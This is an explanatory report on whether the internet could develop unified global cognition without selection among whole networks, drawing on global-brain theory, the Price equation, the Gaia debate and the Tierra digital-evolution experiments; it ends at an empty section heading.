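# Whether the Internet Could Develop Global Cognition Without an Evolutionary Selection Process

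## What is being asked, and what the words mean

The global brain is the idea that people, computers and the networks joining them form, or will form, one information-processing system. *The Global Brain FAQ*, from Principia Cybernetica, an online project of systems theorists, compares this system to a nervous system for all of humanity and adds that no person, organisation or computer controls it. Other writers call it the world brain, the planetary brain or the noosphere. Some of them expect the internet to grow into such a brain without anyone designing it. Sceptics object that every known brain belongs to an animal, and that natural selection acted on those animals as wholes for hundreds of millions of years. The internet has no such history because there is only one internet.

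When a person asks a travel site for a trip to Lisbon, the site's server calls on a second server for timetables, a third for hotel prices, a fourth to check the card payment and a fifth to translate reviews. Some of the callers are software agents, programs that pursue a task on their own and exchange messages or services with other programs. In service optimisation, each server adjusts itself, or its operator adjusts it, to answer its own callers better or more cheaply. Nobody involved has to think about the network as a whole. The question is whether thousands of servers doing this for decades, and calling on each other more and more, could come to perceive, remember and decide as one system, although no population of internets ever competed.

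People who think the Internet could develop global cognition without evolutionary selection rely on self-organisation, meaning order that arises from the interactions of parts without a designer or controller arranging the whole. Sceptics expect local improvement to produce better servers without improving the Internet as a whole.

### How the idea developed

Francis Heylighen, a systems theorist in Brussels, has worked on the idea since the 1990s. In *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, he traces it to several older lines of thought. The British philosopher Herbert Spencer and other nineteenth-century sociologists compared society to a living body, but Spencer did not extend the comparison to a brain. He argued that the members of a society are separate bodies, so no one part of it can become the organ of thought while the rest do not think. H. G. Wells, in *World Brain* (1938), wanted a permanent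 encyclopaedia that anyone on Earth could consult. The French Jesuit and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin expected humanity to grow together into a single thinking layer around the planet.

The phrase "global brain" comes from a 1982 book by the British writer Peter Russell. He based his argument on the observation that, several times in evolution, a new level of organisation had appeared when a system reached about 10 billion closely coupled units. A simple bacterial cell contains roughly that many atoms, and the human cortex, the part of the brain responsible for perception and thinking, contains roughly that many cells. The human population was approaching the same number.

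In *The Global Brain as an Emergent Structure from the Worldwide Computing Network*, Mayer-Kress and Barczys (1995) adopted this argument when the world's population was 5.7 billion. They made one important change, counting computers themselves as processors, where Russell had treated them as the wiring between people. In their analogy, a user at a workstation corresponds to the body of a nerve cell, the cables and satellite links to its fibres, and a packet of data to the signal that crosses from one cell to the next.

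Heylighen later dismissed the number as a coarse analogy because the brain has some 100 billion neurons, not 10 billion. But Mayer-Kress and Barczys were counting only the cortex, which weakens this objection. His stronger objection is that a count alone doesn't explain why a new level of organisation should emerge, or by what steps. (To "emerge" can mean that a property of the whole is hard to predict from the parts, or that nobody could deduce it from them even in principle.) Mayer-Kress and Barczys did add that the connections must be numerous enough and of "the right kind", but what needs explaining is which kind is right.

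In 1996 Heylighen and the American mathematician Ben Goertzel founded the Global Brain Group, a small circle with a mailing list. Russell, Mayer-Kress and the French futurist Joël de Rosnay joined. That year Heylighen and his student Johan Bollen also proposed a way for the web to learn from the paths its readers take.

The group held its first workshop at the Free University of Brussels on 3–5 July 2001, and the Global Brain Institute keeps the abstracts online. Heylighen told the meeting that most of the global brain was already emerging "bottom-up", though he thought the hardest problems would also need agreements on global governance. Bruce Edmonds, of the Centre for Policy Modelling in Manchester, raised the evolutionary objection. He concluded that the internet as a whole cannot become a global brain, however sophisticated the interactions inside it, but allowed that parts of it might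 if they became distinct units that could copy themselves reliably.

Heise's *Biology, Evolution and the Global Brain* oversimplifies by putting evolutionary scientists among the sceptics and computer specialists among the believers, because Heylighen builds his own theory on variation and selection. He had the argument again twenty years later with the American evolutionary biologist David Sloan Wilson. In *Glimpsing the Global Brain*, Heylighen and Wilson (2021) agree that improving the parts of a complex system one by one does not optimise the whole. They disagree about the remedy, and neither persuaded the other. Wilson holds that "system-level adaptation requires system-level selection", while Heylighen thinks that parts which keep adjusting to their neighbours can together adjust the whole.

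### Three claims that often run together

Someone who calls the internet a brain may mean only that it processes information. It does, for example when routers send data around a failed machine by whatever path is open. But a telephone exchange processes information too, so this is little evidence that the internet could develop cognition.

A stronger claim is that the internet has, or will have, unified cognition, meaning that the system as a whole perceives, remembers, learns and decides, and its parts serve common ends. A honeybee swarm is a good small example of unified cognition because its parts are separate bodies. When a colony splits, the departing swarm must find a new cavity to nest in. Wilson, drawing on research by Thomas Seeley and his associates, compares the swarm to a discerning house-hunter that scouts and evaluates the available options. He describes the individual bees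 as acting more like neurons than like independent decision-makers.

The third claim is that the internet is or will become conscious. De Rosnay predicted in Brussels that a sufficiently linked web would probably turn into a new form of life and gradually become conscious of its own existence. Sejnowski, in *The net is evolving a structure not unlike the human brain*, considers the same possibility from neuroscience. He draws on a speculation by Christof Koch and Francis Crick that the key to consciousness lies in how distant neurons coordinate despite having few connections.

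This report addresses the second claim, which does not depend on the third. A swarm, for example, can choose its nest site well or badly whether or not it feels anything. Some definitions, however, make it easy to infer the third claim from the second. Principia Cybernetica defines feelings as the reactions of a goal-seeking system to whatever helps or hinders its goals, and treats them as a lower level of consciousness. On those definitions, a network with goals has feelings more or less automatically. Anyone who thinks that feeling involves more than reacting will reject that inference.

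People also slip from the first claim to the second, usually by appealing to "collective intelligence", the ability of a group to do better than its members. At the Brussels workshop, Craig Kaplan of the American firm iQ Company described a prototype that made stock-trading decisions from the judgements of many people. It beat the NASDAQ index by 12.40% over eleven trading days, and it did better when more people took part. Eleven days is weak evidence about the stock market, and even a solid result would show only that pooling judgements can improve an answer. Pooling can do that without giving the group a memory of its own or any way to settle disputes about what the answer is for.

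### Four working tests

This report uses the following four tests to judge whether a network has unified cognition. They are a working choice, not a standard list, and other choices would be defensible.

1. Information from one part can guide any other part.
2. The whole learns from results.
3. The system settles conflicts between its parts in favour of common ends.
4. The organisation outlasts the replacement of its parts.

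The four tests resemble ideas already in the literature. *Design for an Individual*, a theoretical paper on how evolution makes new individuals out of groups, treats information integration and collective action as abilities that organised relationships between components should make possible. Mayer-Kress and Barczys expected a global brain to learn, adapt and keep working through many disturbances. The tests deliberately leave out selection, because if a history of selection were part of what "unified cognition" means, the sceptics would be right by definition.

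A network passes the first test if information that arrives in one place changes behaviour wherever it matters. A connection alone is not enough. Almost any machine on the internet can already send a packet to almost any other. In the cortex, by contrast, the chance that two given neurons are directly connected is less than one in a million, as Sejnowski points out, yet widely separated groups of neurons appear to exchange information efficiently when they briefly synchronize. Suppose the payment server in the travel example detects that a hotel is a fraud. If the price server keeps recommending the hotel and the translation server keeps passing along its glowing reviews, the network fails the test, however fast its cables are. Mayer-Kress and Barczys predicted a similar ability for the global brain, an associative memory in which a small, unspecific cue retrieves a large amount of scattered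 information.

The second test requires the system as a whole to learn. Every server in the example could learn and the traveller could still miss a train, for instance because the timetable server has become faster by reusing old answers. The system as a whole learns only if the missed train changes how the servers work together the next time.

Large systems most often have trouble with the third test. Heylighen points to free riders, components that profit from others' efforts and invest nothing in return, and concludes that humanity is not yet a superorganism, a society integrated enough to count as one living thing. Principia Cybernetica compares the global brain to a market, whose overall goal is to satisfy what the public wants. On that view, the internet's "common ends" belong to its users, and the network has none of its own. This does not disqualify the network, because the ends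 may come from anywhere, as long as something in the system resolves conflicts between the parts in favour of those ends.

Spencer used a version of the fourth test when he listed, among the marks of a social organism, a life immensely longer than the lives of its units. The internet passes easily, since it has outlasted most of the machines that made it up in 1995. A river also passes, because it keeps its course while all its water changes. Wilson makes a related point that some ecosystems settle into a stable configuration of species without working well as ecosystems. Durability alone therefore counts for little. The organisation that shares information, learns and settles conflicts has to survive the replacement of parts.

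### Selection of parts and selection of wholes

Natural selection is change in a population whose members vary, pass on their traits and differ in survival or reproduction because of those traits. The usual formulation comes from the American geneticist Richard Lewontin, who in 1970 reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions: variation, inheritance and differences in fitness, meaning success in leaving offspring or copies. Edmonds's requirement that the units replicate, vary and undergo selection is much the same. None of these conditions requires genes, so computer programs can meet them. The unit can be a cell, an animal or a whole colony of animals, and what selection produces depends heavily on which it is.

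Suppose a network contains 900 servers that wait ten seconds before repeating an unanswered request and 100 that repeat it ten times a second. The fast repeaters get their answers sooner, so operators copy them, and their number grows by half each month while the number of slow repeaters stays level. All three of Lewontin's conditions hold: the waiting time varies, copies inherit it, and it affects how many copies operators make. After six months the fast repeaters outnumber the slow ones by about 1,140 to 900, and after a year by nearly 13,000 to 900. By then repeated requests clog the links and answers arrive late for every server. Selection among the servers has made the network as a whole work worse.

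For selection to act on whole networks, there would have to be many separate ones, say a hundred, with different mixtures of patient and impatient servers. People who wanted a new network would copy the fastest existing one, including its mixture of servers. Networks full of impatient servers would then rarely be copied, even though impatient servers still did better than patient ones within each network. Biologists call this between-group selection because it acts on differences between groups rather than among the members of one group.

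Wilson (2016), in *Two Meanings of Complex Adaptive Systems*, makes the corresponding distinction between two kinds of system. Some systems are adaptive as systems, such as brains, immune systems and colonies of social insects. Others, such as ecosystems of many species, merely consist of agents that each follow their own adaptive strategy. The phrase "complex adaptive system" covers both, so it is easy to assume that the second kind has the strengths of the first. Wilson's general rule is that only selection at the level of the whole produces a system of the first kind, and that selection below that level tends to undermine it. The thousands of servers in the travel example plainly form a system of the second kind. The dispute is over whether they could also become a system of the first kind.

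Principia Cybernetica mentions two rivals to the internet, the French Minitel and the former CompuServe, as centralised services that could also have supported a global brain. These networks differed from the internet and lost out to it, so there was variation and differential survival among whole networks. There was no inheritance, however, because no network left a line of offspring that took over its design with small changes in each generation. This was selection by persistence, which sorts systems by how long they last. It can remove a bad network, but because nothing reproduces, it doesn't produce varied copies of a good one.

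## The argument that coherent cognition needs selection among whole systems

Slate's *Could the Internet Ever “Wake Up”?* (2012) includes answers to that question from several scientists and writers. The physicist Sean Carroll, then at Caltech, thought it unlikely. He granted that the internet could have the computational capacity of a conscious brain. But real brains had gone through millions of generations of natural selection, he said, and "I don't see anything analogous that would be coaxing the Internet into consciousness".

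Carroll was speaking of consciousness, but his argument applies at least as well to unified cognition. Selection acts through behaviour. An animal that notices a predator, remembers where the predator hunts and quickly picks an escape route leaves more offspring, so selection explains fairly directly why perception, memory and decision work together in one body. Selection may also explain feeling, but that depends on whether feeling affects behaviour, which philosophers dispute.

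In the same article, the science-fiction novelist Robert Sawyer called the internet a one-off with neither rivals nor companions, a point Carroll did not make. Sawyer concluded only that it would have an odd psychology. The sceptics' argument combines his observation with Carroll's. In a commentary on Science 2.0, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci sided with Carroll against the neuroscientist Christof Koch, who thought that enough complexity might produce consciousness. Pigliucci replied that in that case ecosystems ought to be conscious too.

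But "anything analogous" is too broad. A 1997 Salon article on the historian George Dyson described a network in which pieces of code move from node to node, mutating and reshaping themselves to suit circumstances. Selection can act on programs, such as the servers described in the previous section. Carroll's point holds in a narrower form, that nothing comparable acts on the internet as a whole.

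### Three claims of different strength

The sceptics' most modest claim is that brains arose by selection. Biologists hardly dispute this, but it does little to show that cognition requires selection, since wings also arose by selection and people built aircraft without it.

A bolder claim is that only selection can build organisation of this kind. NetFuture quotes the British biologist Richard Dawkins, who wrote in 1996 that wherever nature presents a strong enough illusion of good design, "natural selection is the only known mechanism that can account for it". Dawkins was writing about nature, which leaves out anything that engineers make. And "only known" is weaker than "only possible". Still, his remark puts a fair burden on anyone who expects a global brain to form by itself, because that person has to name another mechanism and show that it can do the work. (Learning inside a single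 network is the obvious candidate.)

John Stewart, a theorist attached to the Free University of Brussels, points out in *Evolutionary Possibilities* (2017) that selection cannot create a form of organisation that is unable to sustain itself in the first place. Something else has to produce the form before selection can favour it. Stewart thinks biologists often forget this because they start from organisms that can already produce an almost unlimited range of variants.

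The most specific of the three claims is that only selection between groups can stop the parts of a system from exploiting the whole. This could be true even if selection is not the only way to build a coordinated system. Engineers might design a well-coordinated network that later breaks down because each server exploits it for its own advantage. Unlike the other two claims, this one has some exact mathematics behind it.

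### Free riding and the arithmetic of groups

Free riders can destroy the system they depend on. Heylighen and Campbell (1995), in *Selection of Organization at the Social Level*, give the example of a public transport system funded by individual contributions. Everybody benefits from it, but passengers who don't pay benefit most. If the most successful individuals are copied most, these passengers multiply until the system collapses. The writer Howard Bloom applied this to the global brain in Heise. He argued that if evolution rewards only individuals, people will withhold any knowledge that might give others an advantage, and the web will become "a barracuda pit". But Bloom believed that selection between groups had made people more generous than that.

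One part's self-improvement can also help the others. Heylighen and his co-author, the American psychologist Donald Campbell, sort interactions by how one part's gain affects the other parts. In a lichen, an alga makes food from sunlight and a fungus turns that food into resources the alga cannot make, so an improvement in either helps both. At the other extreme, each tree in a forest grows taller to escape its neighbours' shade, until all of them receive about as much light as before but need thick trunks and are more likely to fall. Parts tend to help each other when they differ and to compete when they are alike. In the travel example from the previous section, a better timetable server helps the payment server, because more travellers reach the checkout. Two timetable servers that compete for the same link are like the trees.

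Heylighen and Campbell also give a reason why selection of parts is usually faster than selection of wholes. The number of possible arrangements of a whole is the product of the numbers of possibilities for each part. Testing every setting of a server with two settings takes two trials, but a network of twenty such servers has over a million combinations that trial and error among whole networks would have to search through.

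The American George Price, working in London, published an equation in 1970 that shows exactly how selection at two levels adds up. He extended it to groups two years later. For a population whose members either cooperate or ride free, and whose copies always inherit the habit, it reads:

w̄ × Δp = Cov(Wₖ, pₖ) + E(Wₖ × Δpₖ)

- p is the share of cooperators in the whole population, and Δp is the change in that share after one round of copying.
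- w̄ is the average fitness of all agents, meaning the number of copies they leave on average.
- pₖ is the share of cooperators in group k, and Δpₖ is the change in that share within the group.
- Wₖ is the average fitness of the agents in group k.
- Cov is the covariance across groups. For each group, take the amount by which its fitness exceeds the overall average and multiply it by the amount by which its share of cooperators exceeds the overall share. The covariance is the average of these products.
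- E is an average across groups. In both Cov and E, larger groups count for more.

The covariance is the between-group term, and it is positive when groups with more cooperators do better. The other term on the right is the within-group term, and it is negative when cooperators become a smaller share of their own groups.

Suppose cooperating means checking hotels for fraud and passing the warnings on. This lowers an agent's fitness by 1 unit and yields 3 units, which its group shares equally. Every agent has a baseline fitness of 10. In a single network where half the agents cooperate, everyone receives 1.5, so free riders end with 11.5 and cooperators with 10.5. Now suppose the same agents live in two separate networks of equal size, one with 80% cooperators and the other with 20%.

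| | Cooperators before | Cooperators' fitness | Free riders' fitness | Average fitness | Cooperators after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 50% | 10.5 | 11.5 | 11.0 | 47.7% |
| Group A | 80% | 11.4 | 12.4 | 11.6 | 78.6% |
| Group B | 20% | 9.6 | 10.6 | 10.4 | 18.5% |
| A and B together | 50% | 11.04 | 10.96 | 11.0 | 50.2% |

In each group, free riders' fitness is exactly 1 higher than cooperators', so the share of cooperators falls. Across both groups combined, however, that share rises because most cooperators are in the fitter group. In the equation, the between-group term is 0.18 and the within-group term is −0.16. Their sum, 0.02, divided by the average fitness of 11, gives a rise of about 0.2 percentage points. For the single network, the within-group term is −0.25. The between-group term is zero because it is a covariance, which can be nonzero only when there are at least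 two groups that differ.

This advantage for cooperators is fragile. If the two groups started with 70% and 30% cooperators instead, the overall share of cooperators would fall to 48.8%. Even with 80% and 20%, the overall share rises for only five rounds, to 50.7%, then falls because free riders keep gaining inside both groups. For cooperation to last, new groups have to keep forming with fresh differences between them. That happens when cooperative groups found daughter groups, as whole animals do but the internet does not.

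With only one network, the between-group term is zero and only the within-group term remains, so cooperation survives if something inside the network rewards it. The equation also doesn't specify what counts as a group. The internet contains companies, platforms and regional networks that compete with one another. But selection between companies favours cooperation inside each company, and it may harm relations between companies. Heylighen and Campbell call this "clique selfishness". They warn that conflict between groups has shaped the habits that hold groups together, so these habits work against global cooperation.

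### How cells and insects came to work as wholes

Evolution has turned competing parts into single units several times. *Towards a general theory of the major cooperative evolutionary transitions* (Stewart, 2020) describes these events as smaller entities cooperating and giving rise to larger ones that evolve and adapt as coherent wholes. Complex cells arose this way from communities of simpler cells, and many-celled organisms from complex cells. Ryan explains in a doctoral thesis that these transitions are hard for evolutionary theory because they change the level at which evolution acts.

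A cell that divides faster than its neighbours leaves more descendants inside an animal's body, even when the growth kills the animal, as a cancer does. Heylighen and Campbell rely here on the American biologist Leo Buss, who counted how often cells had made the transition to many-celled life. Of 23 groups of protists (organisms with complex cells, most of them single-celled), 17 include many-celled forms, but only three lineages, the plants, the fungi and the animals, developed specialised cell types in more than a handful of species.

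In animals, several arrangements limit the conflict. The cells of a body carry the same genes, so a skin cell that helps the body reproduce also helps pass on its own genes. Only the germ cells, which make eggs and sperm, contribute to the next generation, so a skin cell that multiplies at the body's expense has no lasting descendants. Cells also receive signals from their neighbours that start or stop their growth. Nothing in the body coordinates these signals centrally. Heylighen and Campbell argue that selection among whole organisms keeps the signals well adjusted, because animals with badly adjusted signals leave fewer offspring.

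Ant colonies took a different route, which probably began with daughters that delayed breeding and helped their mother raise her brood. A fertile queen also releases a chemical that keeps other females infertile. Each worker would benefit genetically from breeding, but she also benefits when her sisters don't breed. So workers spread the queen's chemical to their sisters and eat the eggs that some of them still lay. Once workers were reliably sterile, competition within the colony nearly ceased. Selection between colonies could then dominate, and specialised workers and soldiers evolved.

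This history mostly supports the sceptics. In both cases, selection of whole animals and whole colonies tuned the controls. But the ants' policing also benefited the individual workers who did it, so some enforcement can come from a system's parts before selection of whole systems has fully tuned the controls.

Heylighen and Campbell reached the sceptical conclusion in 1995, when they wrote that an integrated social system can evolve only if selection shifts from individuals to groups. Heylighen, the best-known theorist of the global brain, was then much closer to David Sloan Wilson's position than he was in their 2021 exchange. He and Campbell proposed that the shift happens through a "shared control", a set of instructions that stays virtually identical in every member. What is good for one copy is then good for all of them, so the conflict between part and whole disappears. Genes serve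 as the shared control in a body, and shared beliefs do so less reliably in a human group.

Software is unusually well suited to the role. An operator can install the same program on ten thousand machines and reject any copy that differs by a single character. Tyler, in *One Big Orgainsm*, imagines something similar for living things, in which a dominant organism clones itself many times and uses gene sequencing to remove every mutant at birth. But identical copies protect the whole only if their shared instructions are good. If a program doesn't wait long enough between transmissions, ten thousand copies of it will clog the links, and somebody or something has to choose a better program.

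### Managers inside a single system

Stewart's theory of "managers" is the fullest reply to the claim that only selection between groups can control exploitation. It starts from a condition he calls consequence-capture, in which each agent receives enough of the benefits and harms its actions bring to others that it serves the organisation by pursuing its own interest. Ordinary arrangements, such as two animals trading favours, relatives helping each other, or favours passing around a circle back to the giver, achieve this only in part. Free riders can still take without giving, and nothing matches what contributors receive to what they give up.

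A manager is an agent, or a set of agents, with the power to constrain the rest. It punishes or excludes free riders and directs resources to useful contributors who would otherwise go without. Stewart applies the idea broadly, to the chief executive of a company, to a government that fines tax evaders and pays for an army, and to the RNA molecules in early cells, which suppressed wasteful chemical reactions and supported useful ones. Management can also be internal to the members, as when everyone in a tribe has absorbed the same customs and shuns anyone who breaks them. In all these cases, the constraints influence the members but are not influenced by them in return.

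In the single network from the numerical example, where half the agents cooperate, a manager could add a rule that fines every free rider 2 units. Cooperators still have 10.5, but free riders drop from 11.5 to 9.5. After one round of copying, the cooperators' share rises from 50% to 52.5%. The between-group term is still zero because there is only one network. Selection between groups is therefore not always needed to stop parts from exploiting the whole, since a rule that changes the payoffs inside one system can also do it.

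However, somebody has to collect the fine. Suppose some of the cooperators volunteer, and each loses 0.5 units by policing. They end with 10 units, while cooperators who leave the policing to others keep 10.5. The volunteers dwindle, the fines stop, and free riding returns. Stewart answers that a manager has the power to take part of what the organisation produces for itself. It therefore gains when the organisation does well, which gives it a reason to manage well.

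That answer works only if the manager cannot choose its own share too freely. A manager that takes 10% from a network producing 1,000 units receives 100. If it raised its levy to 60% and output fell to 400 units as a result, it would receive 240, and the network would be much worse off. Stewart lists the ways in which politicians, officials and companies use public institutions for private ends, and he accepts that modern societies fall well short of his standard. He proposes a further layer of institutions that gives those who govern an incentive to govern well. But that layer needs its own enforcers, who could also use their position for private ends.

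In biology, competition between managed wholes limits how much managers can take, because a cell whose managing molecules took too much would leave fewer descendants than a better-run cell. Stewart's general model also starts from a population of competing agents, and he places the managed organisation inside a larger, unorganised population. Managers therefore explain how cooperative wholes can arise in his model, but competition still helps to eliminate the bad ones. A single internet whose manager took too much would have no better-run internet to compete with.

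A coordinator can emerge without competition between groups. Heylighen and Campbell describe a series of laboratory studies, in a format that Alex Bavelas introduced, in which groups of five people had to find the best poker hand among the cards they held between them. In some groups messages could pass only around a circle, in others everybody could write to everybody, and in others all messages went through one person at a hub. The groups with a hub did best, even when the least able member occupied it. When the groups with every channel open played repeatedly, they gradually began to use a hub and stopped using many of their other links. They did this without competing for survival, but the members of each group all wanted the same thing. The studies therefore show that coordination can arise by itself but provide little evidence about free riding. Heylighen and Campbell add that whoever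 occupies the hub has the best opportunity to exploit the role for private gain.

On the internet, the managers are mostly people. Engineers write standards, operators disconnect abusive machines, and courts punish fraud. People can foresee congestion and change a rule before the network fails, so they don't have to wait for rival networks to compete. Whether this counts as a global brain forming by itself depends on whether these people are part of the system. They are under the definition of a global brain, which includes people. But if the claim is that servers and agents will become one mind by serving their users and each other, with nobody managing the whole, then human rule-makers are outside help. Turney (2021), who examines Stewart's theory, finds that it fits the cultural evolution of corporations, whose managers are also people who can plan.

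Bloom's article in Heise describes how T cells that recognise an invader multiply explosively, while those of no present use lose resources and often die. This selection among parts of one body serves the whole because the body rewards cells for recognising invaders. But selection among whole animals produced that reward system, so the example does not answer the sceptics' question of how parts could come to serve a whole without such selection.

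Management by shared customs avoids the problem of a greedy ruler, since every member carries the rules. But Stewart notes that members of such a society treat innovators much like free riders, because both depart from the common pattern. A network in which every server enforced one fixed set of rules might likewise settle its conflicts well but learn slowly. It would then meet only some of the previous section's tests for unified cognition.

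### The same dispute over Gaia

Biologists have already argued at length about a system that is the only one of its kind. In 1974 the British scientist James Lovelock and the American biologist Lynn Margulis proposed, in the Gaia hypothesis, that all living things together act as a single entity that regulates the chemistry of the air and perhaps the climate, and so keeps the Earth fit for life.

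The Canadian molecular biologist W. Ford Doolittle objected to the Gaia hypothesis in his 1981 essay *Is Nature Really Motherly?* His main argument, which Meynell and Lopez quote in *Gaia*, is that a species may harm the planet for thousands or millions of years before it suffers the consequences. Long before then, irresponsible mutants with a temporary advantage will have replaced the responsible members of their species. This is the free-rider problem with a time lag. Carelessly run servers pose the same problem if the damage appears only after their operators have profited and moved on.

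Dawkins extended the objection in *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), arguing that the Earth could evolve planetary adaptations as animals evolve theirs only if there were rival Gaias on other planets. The universe would be full of dead planets whose regulation had failed, with a few well-regulated ones. Successful planets would also have to reproduce by seeding their forms of life elsewhere. He doubted that selection within one planet could produce these adaptations instead, since it would face all the known difficulties of group selection. His argument applies almost unchanged to the internet.

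Doolittle later changed his mind, at least about whether Gaia was possible. In *Natural Selection Through Survival Alone, and the Possibility of Gaia* (2014) and later works, including the book *Darwinizing Gaia* (2024), he proposed widening natural selection to include persistence as well as reproduction. He drew on the philosopher Frédéric Bouchard, who had argued that differences in persistence can partly substitute for differences in reproduction. Doolittle applied the idea to the Earth in two ways. One treats all present life as a single family descended from one ancestor. Other families of early organisms presumably lived beside it and died out, so Gaia can be treated as the survivor of a competition.

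His other proposal is known by the phrase "it's the song, not the singers". The nitrogen cycle is one such song. Many species can perform each of its steps, so the pattern of activity can persist as one species replaces another. The internet is a close parallel because it has outlasted most of its early machines. The idea also explains how a whole can keep its organisation without leaving offspring. But the persistence of a pattern does not show that it regulates anything, let alone that it perceives or decides.

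Meynell and Lopez, in a 2025 preprint, think Dawkins showed only that the Earth is not a Darwinian individual, meaning a member of a population that can undergo natural selection. It may still be an organism, which they describe as a system of different parts that work together to maintain the whole. Their example is a person and their gut microbes. People acquire these microbes from many places, not only from their parents, so the combination has no single line of descent, but it digests food as an integrated whole. They conclude that parts can evolve separately and still produce an adaptation that appears only in the combination, so there is no need to stretch the meaning of reproduction as Doolittle does.

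The distinction is a good one, and it means we cannot conclude that the internet can't be an organised whole just because there is only one. But the gut is weaker support than it seems, because human bodies belong to a population, and selection has long shaped them to live with microbes, feed them and keep them in check. The Earth has no such host, and neither does the internet, unless its human operators act as one.

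Arthur and Wilkinson (2026) criticize Doolittle from the opposite side in *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?*, first posted as a preprint in October 2025. They support the Gaia hypothesis and think it does not need to be Darwinian. They argue that a theory of the planet must be consistent with natural selection, just as it must be consistent with chemistry, but that natural selection does not have to explain everything in it. They also complain that Doolittle ignores decades of computer models. The best known is Daisyworld, an imaginary planet where dark daisies warm the surface and pale ones cool it, which keeps the temperature steady. Doolittle says that the modellers "baked in" this regulation. Arthur and Wilkinson cite in reply a later model by Hywel Williams and Timothy Lenton, in which nutrient recycling emerges even though the model contains only simple rules for how microbes reproduce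 and mutate.

These models are the best evidence in the Gaia debate that a lone system can develop useful order. But that order is a steady temperature or a cycle of nutrients, and a thermostat can hold a temperature steady. A system would need much more than this to combine scattered information, learn from its mistakes and choose between courses of action.

### What persistence can build

Doolittle's persistence is the same process as the selection by persistence in the previous section. Arthur and Wilkinson call one form of it almost a tautology, because things that survive must have properties that let them survive. They think applying this form to Gaia amounts to little more than saying that the Earth suits life because otherwise nobody would be here to notice. They think persistence can explain more if the surviving things also change over time.

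Suppose there are 1,000 separate networks, half of them fragile and half robust. Each fragile network has a 10% chance of collapsing in any year, and each robust one has a 1% chance. After twenty years, about 61 fragile and 409 robust networks remain, so the robust share has risen from 50% to 87%. This sorting has not improved any individual network. If unified cognition required twenty separate features, and each arose independently by chance in half of all networks, only about one network in a million would have them all. Persistence could preserve such a network, but there would have to be about a million networks at the start to expect even one.

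Reproduction changes the odds because it lets the features accumulate in steps. A network with eleven of the features would leave more copies than one with ten, some of those copies would have twelve, and so on. The internet leaves no copies of itself, so it cannot acquire the features this way.

Selection can also act on a lone system, through what Arthur and Wilkinson call sequential selection. The system passes through many states, and stable states last longer than unstable ones, so it undergoes a series of trials without needing rivals. How much this can build depends on what is kept after each trial. A single network that needs the same twenty features, each with an even chance of working, would again take about a million attempts on average if every failure wiped out the whole arrangement. If each failure removed only the features that did not work, the network would have all twenty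 after about six rounds on average.

So persistence can build something in a single system, provided it retains its partial successes. But the second calculation generously assumes that a missing feature always causes a failure and that the failure removes only what is faulty. This is plausible for some abilities. A network that cannot detect a broken link will lose traffic until somebody or something repairs it, and arrangements that reroute traffic will outlast those that don't. Persistence could therefore favour the limited sensing and memory that keep the network running.

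Most of what unified cognition requires has no such connection with survival. If the price server keeps recommending a fraudulent hotel, travellers lose money but the internet carries on as before. An internet that settled every conflict in favour of its users might last no longer than one that cheated them, and might even fail sooner, because checks and disputes use up resources. Selection for persistence would favour cognition only where it made the network more durable.

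Selection would still continue inside the network. Tyler considers what would happen if all life on Earth fused into one organism. Natural selection between organisms would end, and without rivals the organism would face no pressure to improve. Its parasites, however, would still vary, reproduce and adapt to its weaknesses. The internet already has parasites such as spam, fraud and malicious programs. Attackers copy whatever gets through, so their attacks improve step by step in a way that the internet as a whole cannot.

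## Experiments with programs that reproduce

Since about 1990, researchers have built closed computer environments in which programs copy themselves, make copying errors and compete for space. These environments meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Nobody has bred competing internets, so these experiments are the closest thing to a test of what happens when software undergoes the selection that sceptics say the internet lacks.

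### Tierra

The ecologist Thomas Ray built the best known of these worlds, Tierra, which he describes in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991). Tierra is a simulated computer with memory for 60,000 instructions. Ray wrote a program of 80 instructions, the "ancestor", and placed a single copy in memory. The ancestor finds its own beginning and end, calculates its length, reserves a block of memory of that size and copies itself there one instruction at a time. Tierra gives each program a slice of processor time in turn. When memory is about 80% full, a routine called the reaper starts removing programs. Older programs tend to go first, and those that make many errors go sooner.

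Tierra produced variation by randomly flipping about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, and occasionally a bit elsewhere in memory. Ray gave the programs no task and did not score them. A program could leave more copies only by copying itself quickly or avoiding deletion by the reaper.

Parasites appeared within the first few million steps. The ancestor used short patterns of inert instructions as labels, and a single flipped bit could turn the label on its copying routine into the label that marks a program's end. A program with this fault measured its own length as 45 instructions instead of 80, so its offspring lacked the copying routine. The offspring could still reproduce by running a neighbour's routine, because Tierra stopped programs from overwriting each other's code but not from running it. They also had much less to copy. When parasites became too common, many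 could no longer find a host nearby, so their numbers fell and the hosts recovered.

Some programs of 79 instructions then proved resistant to the parasites, but a parasite of 51 instructions overcame their resistance. When a parasite ran the copying routine of certain other programs, those programs kept control of its processor and used it to copy themselves. These "hyper-parasites" wiped out the parasites, leaving a community of close relatives. Among those relatives, programs of 61 instructions evolved that could reproduce only next to others of their kind, because each relied on a neighbour to pass control back to it. Cheaters of 27 instructions later appeared between the cooperating neighbours and took control as it passed.

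Nobody had programmed any of this, yet it closely matches the free-rider argument of the previous section, including the link between relatedness and cooperation seen in ant colonies. Each run had only one memory and one community, so the between-group term of the Price equation was zero and nothing favoured communities that kept cheaters out.

Ray also cut the ancestor by hand into two programs, each lacking a part that the other had, which could reproduce only together. This pair is the closest thing in Tierra to two servers that depend on each other's services. Ray did not know whether such pairs ever evolved without his help.

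In another trial, he switched mutation off and let hosts of 20 different sizes compete. After 30 million steps, only eight sizes were left. When he repeated the trial with one type of parasite added, 16 sizes, including the parasite's, remained after 35 million steps. The parasites kept the community more diverse, although each only copied itself. This is the kind of order Wilson finds in ecosystems, but it did not enable the community to act as a unit.

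Tierra's main limitation was that short programs usually outcompeted longer ones. Messenger's *Digital Darwinism* (1992) reported a program of just 22 instructions that copied itself almost six times faster than the ancestor. When Ray gave programs processor time in proportion to their length, sizes stayed near 80 instructions for hundreds of millions of steps and then jumped to between 400 and 800. But longer programs are not necessarily more capable. Ray later wrote in *Evolution of Complexity* that Tierra always ends in "permanent evolutionary stasis". He thought the community of programs might have become more complex before that point, but the individual programs generally had not.

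### Network Tierra

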